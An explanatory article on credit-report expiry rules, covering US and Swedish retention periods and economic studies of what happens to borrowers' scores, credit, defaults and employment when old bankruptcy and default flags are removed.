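# What removing old negative flags from credit files teaches about data expiry rules for AI decisions

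## What is a negative flag, and why does it leave a credit file?

A negative flag is an entry in a person's credit file that records a bankruptcy, a default, a missed payment or a debt in collection. Most countries with credit reporting limit how long lenders can see such an entry. This limit is the retention period, and the law or industry practice that sets it is an expiry rule, which economists also call mandated information decay. An expiry rule removes true information, some of which would have helped lenders predict who will repay. Economists have used these removals to measure what borrowers whose flags are removed gain, and what lenders and other borrowers lose. The same trade-off arises for AI decision systems, which use a model learned from data to make or shape decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a loan, a job or a flat.

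### Files, bureaus and scores

A credit bureau is a company or public registry that collects repayment records and supplies them to lenders and others. The United States has three large private ones: Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which tens of thousands of firms voluntarily send in records each month, covering roughly nine in ten American adults. In some other countries, the state runs the bureau and requires lenders to take part.

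A credit file is a credit bureau's record of one person. It lists each loan or card with its balance and a monthly history of whether payments were on time or 30, 60 or 90 days late. It also lists debts sent to collection agencies, court records such as bankruptcies, and the firms that have asked to see the file in the past two years. It normally leaves out income and savings. Some people have a thin file, with so little history that each entry matters a lot.

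A credit score is a number computed from the file that ranks people by predicted risk of default. The two main American families of scores, FICO and VantageScore, come from logistic regressions that predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within the next 24 months. If p is the predicted probability, then

score = a − b · ln(p / (1 − p)),

where the developer chooses a and b so that scores typically run from 300 to 850. Equal steps in score therefore mean equal ratios of odds, and very unequal steps in risk. Suppose, to invent a scale, that each 100 points lost multiplies the odds of default by five, starting from 1 to 500 at a score of 800. A fall from 800 to 700 then raises the chance of default from 0.2 to 1 percent, and a fall from 600 to 500 raises it from about 5 to 20 percent.

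The calculation does not take into account why someone missed a payment. Gibbs and colleagues point out that people who fell behind because of a recession, a mass layoff or an illness are treated the same as people who could have paid and did not.

### One borrower over ten years

Ruth Dolan, an invented borrower, falls ill in early 2015, loses her job, and on 10 March misses payments on two credit cards. She never catches up, and about six months later the card companies charge off the accounts, which means they record the balances as losses. On 12 January 2016 she files for bankruptcy under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code.

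*What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) describes what happens to a borrower's debts when she files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy. The court discharges most of them, which permanently bars those creditors from trying to collect, but she still owes her student loans. In exchange, she gives up any assets above an exemption limit that varies by state. Under Chapter 13, she would instead repay part of what she owes over three to five years, and the court would then discharge the rest.

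By the middle of 2016 Ruth owes the card companies nothing, but her file looks worse than ever. It holds two charged-off accounts with zero balances and a public record of bankruptcy. A lender, landlord or employer who checks it in 2019, when she has been back at work for two years, still finds all three entries.

The card accounts leave Ruth's file first, in September 2022. The seven-year period for a charged-off debt starts 180 days after the borrower fell behind, which in her case is early September 2015. The bankruptcy stays on her credit reports until 12 January 2026. Her wage, rent and habits are the same the week it leaves as they were the week before.

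### Retention periods

The American limits come from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and now appear in Section 1681c of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Commerce and Trade*.

| Record | Longest time in a report | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 7 bankruptcy | 10 years | Court's order for relief |
| Chapter 13 bankruptcy | 10 years in law, usually 7 in practice | Court's order for relief |
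| Debt in collection or charged off | 7 years | 180 days after the delinquency began |
| Paid tax lien | 7 years | Date of payment |
| Civil judgment | 7 years, or the statute of limitations if longer | Date of entry |
| Most other adverse items | 7 years | Date of the item |

The statute does not distinguish between chapters of the bankruptcy code. Gibbs and colleagues report that the bureaus remove Chapter 13 cases earlier, which the statute does not require. Congress originally allowed bankruptcies to stay on file for 14 years and cut the period to ten in 1978. PolicyRisk's *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports*, updated in April 2026, reproduces the statute's text with the ten- and seven-year limits still in force.

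The time limits do not apply to a report for a loan or life insurance policy of $150,000 or more, or for a job paying $75,000 or more. Congress last raised those thresholds in 1996, and many ordinary mortgages now exceed $150,000, so the law would let a bureau show Ruth's bankruptcy to a mortgage lender in 2027. The exception seems to matter less in practice, since Gibbs and colleagues say that credit reports do not contain bankruptcies over ten years old.

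Some countries remove negative information from credit files sooner than the United States does. *Why Does Negative Info Stay on Credit Reports for 7 Years?* (Detweiler, 2018) gives three years for Sweden and four for Germany, and the usual period in the United Kingdom is six. However, the American bureaus' trade association told Detweiler that 82 percent of bureaus worldwide keep records for more than four years. *Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2014) reports that over 90 percent of the 113 countries with credit bureaus in January 2007 restricted the reporting of old adverse information. It also reports that countries where bureaus report defaults indefinitely tend to have less private credit relative to national income, but this correlation across very different economies cannot show that removing old records increases lending.

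### The argument in Congress

In the late 1960s American credit bureaus held files on more than 110 million people, most of whom could not see their own files. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1971), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, lists the seven problems that the Senate banking committee wanted to fix. Six concern secrecy, error and intrusion. The last is that an adverse report could stigmatize people permanently, even after their conduct had improved.

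The Senate bill set limits of 14 years for bankruptcies and seven for most other items, but it let bureaus report a debt in collection for longer if a creditor could still sue over it (Congressional Record, 1969). House negotiators wanted a flat seven years. Senator William Proxmire, who managed the bill, said the Senate agreed because the consumer "should not be indefinitely burdened with an adverse credit rating" (Congressional Record, 1970).

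Nobody seems to have derived the seven-year limit from evidence. A congressional staff member told Detweiler that the House had considered three, seven or 14 years, while the Senate at first preferred a "reasonable period of time". The staff member also said that seven years was already common in the industry. The Senate must have dropped its looser wording before November 1969, because its bill had fixed periods by then.

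According to Elul and Gottardi, supporters of forgetting argued that a lasting stigma kept people from making a fresh start and returning to productive life. They also argued that old information might be less reliable or less relevant, and that computers had limited room to store it. The storage argument no longer applies. Researchers can test the claim about relevance by checking whether a ten-year-old bankruptcy still predicts default.

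Opponents replied that a shorter penalty for failure would discourage people from repaying and make it harder for lenders to spot serious bad risks, including fraudsters. They said lenders might respond by tightening credit for everyone, which would hurt the weakest applicants most. They also argued that honest borrowers would end up subsidising dishonest ones. Elul and Gottardi found the same arguments in testimony to the House in 2014.

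Others worried about cost. Senator Wallace Bennett said that the bill would restrict the information available for decisions on credit, insurance and jobs, and that consumers would ultimately pay for the added burden. Cardon (1970), in *Request for Board's report on Fair Credit Reporting Act*, sent the Federal Reserve governors a draft letter to the House committee with a similar warning about impeding the flow of credit information, reducing access to credit and raising its price. Both warnings were about the whole bill, and the time limits were one small part of it.

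### What an expiry rule does and does not do

Public debate often uses the word "forgetting" for several different measures. A standing expiry rule removes each record when it reaches a set age. A one-time deletion removes many records at once, whatever their age. The American credit bureaus combined a one-time deletion with a lasting change in April 2023, when they removed existing unpaid medical collections of $500 or less and stopped reporting new ones. A ban on one use leaves the record in the file but forbids a particular decision maker to rely on it, as when a state stops employers from consulting credit reports that lenders may still read.

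Forgiving a debt is separate from removing its flag. Ruth's discharge in 2016 forgave her debts, but the bankruptcy flag stayed on her file for another decade. Dropping a debt from the file after seven years does not cancel it.

The U.S. Code forbids a credit bureau to include old items in its reports, but does not require the bureau to destroy its own copies. The exception for large loans would make no sense if it did. The rule does not bind lenders either. Musto observes that a card company could apparently refuse a customer over a 12-year-old bankruptcy that it had recorded itself because the bankruptcy involved one of its cards. Under the Act's definitions, a bank's account of its own dealings with a customer is not a consumer report, and Proxmire told the Senate that a loan officer could pass such information to another bank without falling under the Act.

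This favours big firms. Bennett complained that a nationwide motel chain could circulate a list of bad customers among its branches, while an association of independent motels would have to follow the Act's full procedures to do the same. Musto similarly argues that card companies gain a reason to merge, because a larger company has more internal records to draw on. European data protection law applies more broadly to a firm's own files and adds rules for some automated decisions.

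### What happens to prices and effort

Once Ruth's flag has gone, a new lender cannot tell her from someone who never went bankrupt. When a decision maker treats people of different risk alike because it cannot tell them apart, this is called pooling. Suppose a lender has 90 applicants with a 2 percent chance of default and ten former bankrupts with a 12 percent chance. If it recovers nothing from defaulters and only needs to break even, it must charge an interest rate of p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of default. With the flags visible, the first group pays about 2.0 percent and the second about 13.6 percent. With the flags hidden, the average risk is 3 percent and everyone pays about 3.1 percent.

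This can lead to adverse selection, in which low-risk people tend to leave a market when they are charged a price set for a riskier pool. If some of the 90 stop borrowing because 3.1 percent is too much, the average risk among the remaining borrowers rises, the rate rises too, and more borrowers leave.

Moral hazard is a change in behaviour before any default, such as less effort to repay, when the penalty for a bad outcome shrinks. Someone who knows that a bankruptcy will disappear from their file in three years has less reason to avoid one than someone who will carry it for life. But removing the record can also encourage repayment, because a person with a restored reputation has something to lose again. Elul and Gottardi weigh these two effects in one of several models of the best retention period. They also argue that lenders will never choose to ignore information they have.

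### Why the removal date is useful to researchers

What happens to borrowers when a flag appears is a poor guide to its effect, because people go bankrupt after illness, divorce or job loss, which would have damaged their credit even without a flag. The flag's removal, however, follows a legal timetable fixed ten years earlier, so events in the borrower's life that year can't change the date. Little else in bankruptcy law changes at that point. The bar on a second Chapter 7 discharge ends earlier, after six years in the period Musto studied and eight years now.

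The removal of flags allows a quasi-experiment, a study in which a rule or accident, rather than random assignment by researchers, creates comparable treated and untreated groups. Researchers hold older copies of the files, so they can still identify people whose bankruptcies lenders can no longer see. A deleted entry that researchers can still trace is a hidden flag.

One common method is difference-in-differences, which compares changes between groups. Suppose that over the year in which Ruth's cohort lose their flags, their average score goes from 620 to 660. Some of that rise would have come anyway, as people recover and old troubles recede. So the researcher also takes people who filed a few years later and still have their flags, and finds that their average went from 605 to 615. The estimated effect of deletion is

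(660 − 620) − (615 − 605) = 30 points.

The method assumes that Ruth's cohort would also have gained ten points had their flags stayed. A researcher can check whether the two groups' scores changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though not proven. Musto applied this method to an Experian panel of 44,000 people who had a Chapter 7 flag in July 1994. He compared each person losing a flag with the same person a year earlier, then subtracted the change among filers who kept theirs.

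Regression discontinuity looks at the cutoff itself. The researcher plots an outcome Y, such as the credit score, against t, the years since filing, fits a curve on each side of year ten, and measures the gap where the curves meet the line:

effect = (limit of average Y as t falls to 10) − (limit of average Y as t rises to 10).

People a month short of ten years after filing and people a month past it should be alike except for the flag, provided that nothing else changes abruptly at that date and nobody can choose which side of it they fall on. Borrowers cannot change a filing date from a decade ago, but they can choose when to apply for a loan, and someone who knows when the flag will be removed may wait until then. A burst of new borrowing just after year ten would then include loans that people had postponed. The credit score is less open to this problem because it is calculated from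 the file, not from a decision to apply.

Studies of scheduled removals measure what happens to a person who loses a flag under an existing rule. Lenders have already set their prices with the ten-year limit in mind, and borrowers could have known about it before they defaulted. To learn how a different limit would change how hard people try to repay, or the rates that others pay, researchers need a change in the rule itself, such as the Swedish cut in the reporting period that Elul and Gottardi discuss.

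## What happens to a borrower's credit after the flag goes?

A credit score changes as soon as a flag leaves the file, because the scoring formula no longer counts it. Lenders take months to respond, and it takes a year or more to see whether borrowers keep up with their new debts. Most American studies find that scores and card borrowing rise, but results differ on whether people then default more often. The Swedish evidence comes from a cut in the retention period itself.

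### The jump in the score

Musto made the first measurements. Besides the 44,000 bankruptcy filers, his Experian panel held 20,000 people with no bankruptcy flag, and it recorded everyone's FICO score on nine dates between July 1994 and September 1997. A FICO score has no natural unit, so he turned each one into a percentile, meaning the share of the 20,000 who scored lower on the same date. He then fitted an equation to the change in a filer's percentile over year y after the court discharged the debts:

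change = b₀ + b₁·y + b₂·(1 if y = 7) + b₃·(1 if y = 10).

The terms b₀ and b₁ account for ordinary drift. b₂ is the extra change in year seven, when the last missed payments and charge-offs from before the bankruptcy expire, and b₃ is the extra change in year ten, when the bankruptcy flag expires. Musto estimated the equation separately for people who started the year in different parts of the score range.

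| Percentile at start of year | Extra change in year 7 | Extra change in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | +1.4 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| 10 to 20 | +3.6 | +1.1 |
| 20 to 30 | +3.7 | +3.2 |
| 30 to 40 | +2.0 | +10.0 |
| 40 to 50 | −0.7 (not significant) | +19.3 |

A filer in the top band moved past 19 percent of the population in the year the flag was removed, while a filer in the bottom band hardly moved. A lender learns more from an old bankruptcy when the borrower's recent record is clean than when the borrower is already missing payments. Few filers get the largest gain. Of those entering their tenth year, 23 percent were between the 33rd and 50th percentiles and 28 percent were below the 17th.

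### Comparing two kinds of bankruptcy

In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019) used a difference in when credit bureaus remove bankruptcy flags, which is after seven years for Chapter 13 and ten for Chapter 7. For the three years in between, only Chapter 7 filers still have a flag. The data came from a 5 percent sample of American credit files that Equifax supplies to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The economists kept roughly 300,000 people who had filed between 1995 and 2004, had completed their cases, and were aged 30 to 54 at the seven-year mark.

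They grouped filers by chapter, filing date, state and age, and estimated

y(i,t) = group effect(i) + time effect(t) + calendar effect + β(t)·(1 if Chapter 13) + error.

Here y is an outcome such as the credit score, i is the group, and t counts the quarters before or after the seven-year mark. The coefficient β(t) measures how much more the outcome has changed for Chapter 13 filers than for Chapter 7 filers since the quarter before the Chapter 13 flags were removed.

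Many other old missed payments also expire around year seven, so a Chapter 13 filer's score would change then even if the bankruptcy flag stayed. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix that change with the effect of removing the flag. Chapter 7 filers lose those entries at the same time, so subtracting the change in their scores removes the effect of the other expiries. Gross, Notowidigdo and Wang (2018), in *The Marginal Propensity to Consume Over the Business Cycle*, deal with the same problem by leaving out Chapter 13 filers.

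The two chapters attract different people. Chapter 13 lets filers catch up on a mortgage through the repayment plan, and 41 percent of Chapter 13 filers in the sample had a mortgage, against 33 percent of Chapter 7 filers. A constant gap like this does not bias the comparison, and the two groups' scores and card borrowing moved almost in parallel in the years before removal. The comparison can run for only three years after the Chapter 13 flags are removed, because the Chapter 7 flags then disappear too.

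Chapter 13 filers' credit scores rose by about 9 points in the quarter when their bankruptcy flags were removed. On the Equifax scale, this lowered their predicted chance of falling seriously behind on payments within two years from about 32 to 29 percent.

Two further studies cover other kinds of record. *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017) follows 246,000 people in TransUnion files who lost a bankruptcy or charge-off flag between 2004 and 2013. *Credit Scars* (Briones, 2025) examines student loan defaults, which more than one in five American student borrowers experience. Few borrowers manage to repair a defaulted loan through the official programmes, so the default usually stays on file until the seven-year limit removes it.

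| Study | Record removed | Average score before | Gain soon after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Chapter 7 bankruptcy | 616 | 15 points |
| Dobbie and colleagues | Chapter 13 bankruptcy | 594 | 9 points |
| Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney | Bankruptcy | 596 | 14 points |
| Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney | Charge-off | 579 | 15 points |
| Briones | Student loan default | 555 | 15 points |

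The scores come from different formulas, so a point in one row may not equal a point in another. The gains are still similar, and modest on a scale of 300 to 850. They are averages, and Musto's results suggest that some people gain a lot and others almost nothing.

Relabelling a debt can also raise a borrower's score. In October 2008 the bureaus relabelled some old delinquencies and charge-offs as debts discharged in bankruptcy, for Chapter 7 filers whose lenders had not sold the debt to a collection company. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney found that these filers' scores rose by 10 to 18 points relative to those of filers whose debts had been sold. They urge caution because the sample was small and the change came during a financial crisis.

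### New cards and loans

Access to credit cards improves quickly after the flag goes because of how American card companies find customers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a bureau share the files of people who have not applied for credit, as long as the lender makes them a firm offer. When Musto wrote, lenders were sending about 3 billion such offers a year, or one every 12 days to the average household. A former bankrupt whose score jumps will therefore start to receive offers without doing anything.

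Musto found that filers between the 33rd and 50th percentiles gained $1,796 in total card limits in the tenth year, beyond the usual annual change. Those between the 17th and 33rd percentiles gained an extra $1,066 in the tenth year and $1,627 in the eleventh. He detected no gain for filers with lower scores. The higher-scoring filers gained about one extra card for every four people in the tenth year and nearly one for every two in the eleventh.

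His second Experian panel gives more precise timing. It tracked 100,642 people every month from March 1997 to March 2000 and recorded the month in which each flag disappeared. He could follow only 134 people both before and after they lost a Chapter 7 flag. New cards began to appear on their reports about six months after removal, and the burst faded after about a year.

Dobbie and colleagues found that the gain in credit kept growing for three years after the flag was removed. By then, Chapter 13 filers had $1,328 more in card limits than they would otherwise have had (the average before removal was $2,784), and their card balances were $781 higher (the average was $1,819). The TransUnion results are less clear. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney found that people opened about 15 percent more new cards after a bankruptcy flag was removed, with about 30 percent more credit on those cards. But they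 found no reliable jump across all of a person's cards, old and new.

The effect of flag removal on mortgages depends on the state of the lending market. One year after removal, the share of Chapter 13 filers with a mortgage was 2.0 percentage points higher than it would have been otherwise, on a base of 41.0 percent. The whole increase came from people whose flags were removed between 2008 and 2011. Before the financial crisis, subprime lenders were willing to lend to people with a bankruptcy on file, so removing it made little difference. After the crisis, lenders turned such people away, so removal helped them get mortgages. The gain faded and then reversed within three years, but Dobbie and colleagues do not trust their design for mortgages that far out, because owning a home is a main reason for choosing Chapter 13.

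Briones found that former student loan defaulters borrowed more through mortgages, car loans and credit cards. Most of the increase came from people taking out loans they would not otherwise have had, rather than larger loans. Welch's *Financial Consequences of Student Loan Delinquency, Default, and Servicer Quality* (2025) at first seems to contradict this. The US government randomly assigns new student borrowers to servicers, the companies that handle their payments. Welch found that borrowers assigned to a servicer with a default rate one standard deviation higher were 2 percentage points more likely to default, but six years after taking out the loan, their credit scores and access to other credit were no worse.

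Both findings can be true. Welch measures the effect of a default on people who default only because they have a poor servicer. Many student borrowers who default are already behind on other debts, and one more bad entry changes little in a file already full of them. Briones measures what happens years later to everyone whose default expires, including people who have since recovered, for whom the default may be the worst entry left on file.

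### How much of the new credit people use

Gross and colleagues used flag removal to answer a question about the wider economy: when people get access to more credit, how much of it do they spend? Economists call this share the marginal propensity to consume out of liquidity. Their data were credit records held by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, for one in every 48 Americans with a credit file. They took more than 160,000 people whose Chapter 7 flags went between 2004 and 2011. In the year after removal, limits on new cards rose by $778 and balances by $290, so the share is

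290 / 778 = 0.37.

The working paper's main text gives these dollar amounts for each ten-point rise in score, while its abstract gives them for removal as a whole. The ratio is the same either way, and Gross, Notowidigdo and Wang (2020) report it again in the published version, *The Marginal Propensity to Consume over the Business Cycle*.

The share was 0.34 for people who lost their flags in 2004, 0.46 for those who lost them in 2008 and 0.38 for those who lost them in 2011. People seem to use new credit more heavily in bad times, which is also when a flag most reduces their chances of getting a mortgage. People whose flags expire in a recession therefore gain more than those whose flags expire in a boom.

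A card balance is borrowing, and it equals extra spending only under certain conditions. If removing the flag also lowers interest rates, some people may borrow more because credit is cheaper. Gross and colleagues estimate that this changes the ratio of added balances to added credit limits by only about one percentage point. Dobbie and colleagues find a higher ratio, 0.59 after three years, but warn against reading it as pure spending because higher balances can lead lenders to raise limits.

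The other worry is that some of the new borrowing is loans that people had postponed until the flag was removed. Gross and colleagues surveyed 187 former bankrupts online, and only 9.2 percent of the recent Chapter 7 filers could name the year their flag would be removed. They also saw no dip in borrowing just before removal, as there would be if people were waiting for a better score. Mortgages may be different. They rose so quickly after removal that Dobbie and colleagues think borrowers either know the date or apply often enough to benefit soon after it.

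### Do people default more afterwards?

Musto tested whether the 2,888 people in his first panel who had lost their flags by April 1996 did better or worse than predicted by their July 1994 scores, which still took the bankruptcy into account. He based the prediction on the 20,000 people without flags and allowed for the tendency of low scores to rise and high scores to fall over time.

In April 1996 the former bankrupts' scores were about 6 points above the prediction, but by September 1997 they were about 8 points below it. A FICO score drops when someone applies for or opens an account, which can explain part of such a fall, so Musto also looked at missed payments, counting anyone 30 or more days late on an open account. In April 1996 the former bankrupts were no more likely to be late than their earlier records predicted, but by September 1997 they were. They also owed $8,208 more in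 total than predicted, about a quarter of it on cards. Musto concluded that lenders had offered too much credit because the flag was missing, and that the extra debt had led to extra defaults.

The results from the monthly panel were similar but weaker. He could follow 96 people in it for two years after removal. Their scores were 9.7 points above the prediction in the month the flag was removed and 9.9 points below it after 18 months. After 24 months the gap was 5.9 points, too small to tell apart from zero with so few people. Missed payments were higher after two years, but this result was also not significant at the usual level. Extra missed payments were more common in states that let debtors keep more of their property, which fits the idea that some people default by choice. This is the least secure of his results because it divides 96 people by state.

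Later American studies do not find the same harm. In Dobbie and colleagues' study, the score gain shrank from 9.4 points in the first year to 5.5 in the second and 2.2 in the third, but never turned negative. Gross and colleagues followed borrowers for five years and found that they had more credit but no rise in missed payments or debts in collection. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that Musto's result may be specific to his setting. He studied the mid-1990s, when bankruptcy filings were rising fast and lenders were pushing into riskier markets.

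Musto's choice of comparison group may matter more. He measured the immediate jump in scores against other bankrupts who kept their flags, but for later years he used people who had the same score and had never had a flag. Of two people with a score of 620, one may be a former bankrupt who has paid every bill for years and loses points only for the old bankruptcy, while the other may have missed two payments last spring. The second person's score will tend to recover as the missed payments age, but the former bankrupt's has no similar recovery ahead, apart from the jump when the flag goes. Musto's adjustment assumes that both kinds of people's scores drift in the same way, so some of the later gap could have appeared even if removal had done no harm.

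The later studies have weaknesses too. Gross and colleagues measure the effect of removal against a straight line drawn through the years before it, which they say becomes less reliable the further it runs. They find that the gain in credit scores lasts almost unchanged for five years. Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, whose main method is similar, find that it grows slightly by the third year. Only the comparison between Chapter 7 and Chapter 13 filers shows the gain fading. Dobbie and colleagues argue that projecting an old trend is reasonable for one year but doubtful for three, which is a reason to favour the comparison's result. A fading score gain is still compatible with steady repayment, because opening new accounts lowers the score by itself.

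On balance, the American evidence does not show that removing a flag makes people default more than they otherwise would have. Dobbie and colleagues do find that former bankrupts remain riskier than other people with the same new score, but that is a separate question.

### Sweden's shorter retention period

These American studies all look at removals under a fixed rule. *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (Bos and Nakamura, 2014) examines a change in the rule. Swedish law used to require credit bureaus to delete a missed debt three years after the end of the year in which it arose. The leading bureau did this once a year, usually on 31 December, so an entry from January lasted almost four years and one from December just over three. In October 2003 the law changed to set the limit at exactly three years, which cut the average retention period from 42 months to 36.

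The Swedish records, called arrears, cover unpaid parking fines, tax claims and overdrafts as well as loans. A claim of 100 kronor (about $13) is enough to create one, but an arrear can still keep a person from getting credit, a flat or a phone contract. The bureau's score is a predicted chance of default from 0 to 100, so lower is better. When a person's last arrear was removed, the score fell by 14 points on average. When some were removed but others remained, it fell by two. The rate of loan applications nearly doubled, and the number of loans and the total credit limit grew by more than half.

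Scores improved when the flag was removed, then worsened a little, but they stayed much better than before removal for more than two years, unlike in Musto's results. Bos and Nakamura suggest two reasons. An arrear can come from forgetfulness or a legal dispute, so it may be less informative about a person than a bankruptcy. A person with a clean file may also try harder to keep it clean.

To measure the effect of a shorter period, they compared two groups from a random sample of 15,683 people. One group of 113 received their last arrear between January and August 2000 and kept it until the switch in October 2003, an average of three years and five months. The other group of 150 received theirs in the same months of 2001 and kept it for three years. They repeated the comparison on a much larger sample of pawnshop users, with 2,035 people in the group that kept the arrear longer and 2,584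 in the group that kept it for three years.

In the random sample, the difference between the two groups' default rates after removal could be due to chance. Among the pawnshop borrowers, those with the shorter period fell into new arrears at a rate about 15 percent higher over the following two years. This seems odd at first, because both groups faced the same three-year rule from then on and had the same reasons to repay. Bos and Nakamura suggest that people judge the penalty for default from their own experience rather than from announcements. On that view, those who waited less time learned that the penalty is milder.

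A simpler explanation is that the longer wait may have screened out some of the riskier people without changing anyone's behaviour. To count in the longer group, a person had to go about five more months without a new arrear before their last one was removed. Bos and Nakamura accept that this kind of selection can happen, and their comparison cannot fully separate it from a change in effort.

An earlier draft, Bos and Nakamura (2013), gave more weight to the small sample and did not include pawnshop borrowers. It also called the group with the longer period the treated group, the reverse of the labels in the 2014 version. After two years, 82 percent of the 125 people with the longer period had no new arrear, against 73 percent of the 137 people with the shorter one. The longer group's arrears dated from January to August 2000, and the shorter group's from September 2000 to June 2001. Arrears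 are seasonal, so the 2014 version matches the months.

The 2014 version also covers how banks responded, which the draft did not. After the government announced the change in March 2003, the average predicted risk of people who received new credit fell, while the average risk of applicants stayed about the same. Banks appear to have become stricter because they expected more applicants with clean files to have past defaults.

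The change was small. For the second-riskiest fifth of successful applicants, the average predicted chance of default fell by 0.11 percentage points from about 2.3 percent. For the riskiest fifth, the drop was not statistically significant once the economists compared the same people over time. Among pawnshop borrowers, banks became slightly stricter with safer applicants too. Everyone in Sweden faced the new rule at once, so there is no comparison group to show what banks would have done without it. The estimate for the second-riskiest fifth is also no longer significant if the comparison starts six months before the switch instead of 18.

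Overall, unsecured lending to households kept growing even though banks had become stricter. With arrears expiring six months sooner on average, about 14 percent fewer should be on file at any time if people default as often as before. The share of Swedes with an arrear fell to a new low and stayed there. In the population as a whole, the chance of getting a new arrear in any two-month period fell by 0.4 percentage points, from about 2.7 percent. But lending was already rising and arrears were already falling before the change. Bos and Nakamura claim only that they cannot rule out that the shorter period was an improvement.

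## Does removing a flag help people find work or move house?

Employers and landlords look at credit files too. In Sweden, anyone who intends to sign a contract with a person may look up that person's record. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, report that about 15 percent of requests to the leading Swedish bureau come from non-financial firms vetting job applicants, and that these firms employ about 37 percent of the workforce. They used Sweden's October 2003 switch to a strict three-year limit to measure how much a flag harms people at work. They found a large effect, but a much bigger American study found almost none.

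### Two defaults a year apart

Someone who defaulted on 1 February 2000 would have kept the flag until 31 December 2003 under the old practice. The bureaus cleared their backlog when the new rule took effect, so the flag instead disappeared at the end of September 2003, after three years and eight months. Someone who defaulted on 1 February 2001 lost the flag on 1 February 2004, after three years. The second person had a clean file for eleven months of the year in which the flag was removed, and the first person for three. Neither could have anticipated this when they defaulted, because the government didn't announce the change until March 2003. The government made the change because the bureaus were upgrading their computers, not because defaulters had changed.

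Bos and colleagues compared people who defaulted in 2000 with people who defaulted in 2001, and people who defaulted early in a year with people who defaulted late in the same year. They combined the two comparisons because the first alone would mix the effect of the flag with changes in the Swedish economy, and the second alone could be skewed if different kinds of people default in different months. The table gives the average number of months each group carried a flag beyond three years.

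| Month of default | Defaulted in 2000 | Defaulted in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| February to May (early) | 6 | 0 |
| August to November (late) | 0.5 | 0 |

If each term below stands for the share of that group in work, the gap between the cohorts is

G = (early 2001 − late 2001) − (early 2000 − late 2000),

and the estimated effect is G after the flags went minus G before. The same subtraction applied to the months in the table gives (0 − 0) − (6 − 0.5) = −5.5, so the estimate is the effect of carrying a flag for five and a half months less. It assumes that G would have stayed constant if the rule had not changed.

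Bos and colleagues linked credit files to tax and employment records for 332,351 customers of Swedish pawnbrokers, about 5 percent of the country's adults. They kept the 15,232 people who received an arrear in 2000 or 2001 and no further arrear for the next 20 months. Applying the same 20-month test to everyone avoids the selection problem in Bos and Nakamura's comparison. The main estimates leave out people who defaulted in June or July, which leaves 12,664. Many lacked steady work. In the three years before removal, only 43 percent worked for the whole of a given year, though 79 percent earned some wage.

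### More wage work, less self-employment

In the year the flags went, people with the shorter retention period were 2.8 percentage points more likely to work all year and 3.0 points more likely to earn any wage. The gap in all-year work shrank to 1.3 points the following year, which could be chance, but the gap in earning any wage held at 3.0. Annual wages rose by 3,987 kronor, or about $480. Scaled up from 5.5 months to a full year, that is

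480 × 12 / 5.5 ≈ $1,047,

or about 7 percent of average earnings in the sample.

The published version of *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) reports that one more year with a flag reduces employment by 3 percentage points and wages by $1,000. In the 2016 version, the 3 points are the effect of 5.5 months, and only the wage figure is scaled to a year. If employment scaled the same way, a full year would reduce it by more than 6 points. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95 percent interval around the 2.8 points (rounded to 3 above) runs from about 0.3 to 5.3.

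Several checks support the result. Before removal, the gap between early and late defaulters followed the same trend in both cohorts. Bos and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the analysis with people who defaulted in 2001 and 2002, whose retention periods were the same. People who defaulted earlier in the year, and so gained more months without a flag, generally benefited more, though seven extra months raised wages only about twice as much as one.

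Self-employment fell by 1.4 percentage points from about 5 percent, and people also completed slightly less schooling. Bos and colleagues infer that people in this group often run a business or go back to school because they cannot get a job. Swedish student loans do not require a credit check, so a flag does not stop people from borrowing to study.

### Employers or lenders?

Removing a flag hides it from employers and leads lenders to offer more credit, and either change could help someone get a job. For example, they could use a new loan to repair the car they need for work. Cheaper loans would help flagged people find jobs if a lack of credit is holding them back, but would do little if employers are rejecting them because of the flag.

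The size of the effects suggests that employers' response to the removal explains at least part of the wage gain. Removing a flag a year earlier raised borrowing by about $236 and wages by more than four times as much, so easier credit could explain the whole gain only if each borrowed dollar produced more than four dollars of pay. Easier credit should also have helped people start businesses, but self-employment fell. Lenders requested people's files more often after removal, but other firms did not, so people do not seem to have started applying for more jobs.

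Bos and colleagues also looked at spouses. If a shortage of credit was keeping a household from working, removing one partner's flag should help both partners earn more. Among 4,667 people with a partner, the flagged person's disposable income rose by about 3,700 kronor, while the spouse's fell by about 560, which is not distinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence against a credit shortage, because the margin of error is so wide that the spouse could have gained as much as the flagged person.

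The best evidence on why removal helps people find work comes from a difference in what banks and employers can see. Swedish banks that contribute to the bureau see a person's score and number of arrears, while employers see only whether the person has any. Bos and colleagues split the sample at the median of five arrears. Among people with five or fewer, removal raised the chance of earning a wage by 3.0 percentage points but did not increase borrowing. Among people with more than five, it raised the chance by 2.9 percentage points and borrowing by 967 kronor. If credit were driving the job gains, the people who got no extra credit should not have gained jobs. The number of arrears is not random, though, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they want to borrow.

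This also means employers group people who forgot a few bills with people who defaulted many times. Bos and colleagues argue that the more reliable defaulters are therefore penalized too heavily in the job market, unless the number of arrears matters to a bank but not to an employer. An employer with other evidence about an applicant may care less about the flag. Removing the flag raised the chance of earning a wage by 4.4 percentage points for people with 11 or fewer years of schooling and by zero for people with more.

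### Three and a half million former bankrupts

Dobbie and colleagues studied the same question using American data, again comparing Chapter 13 filers with Chapter 7 filers, who keep the flag three years longer. They matched filings from 81 of the 94 federal bankruptcy courts to Social Security records of wages and self-employment income, which gave them a sample of 3.5 million people.

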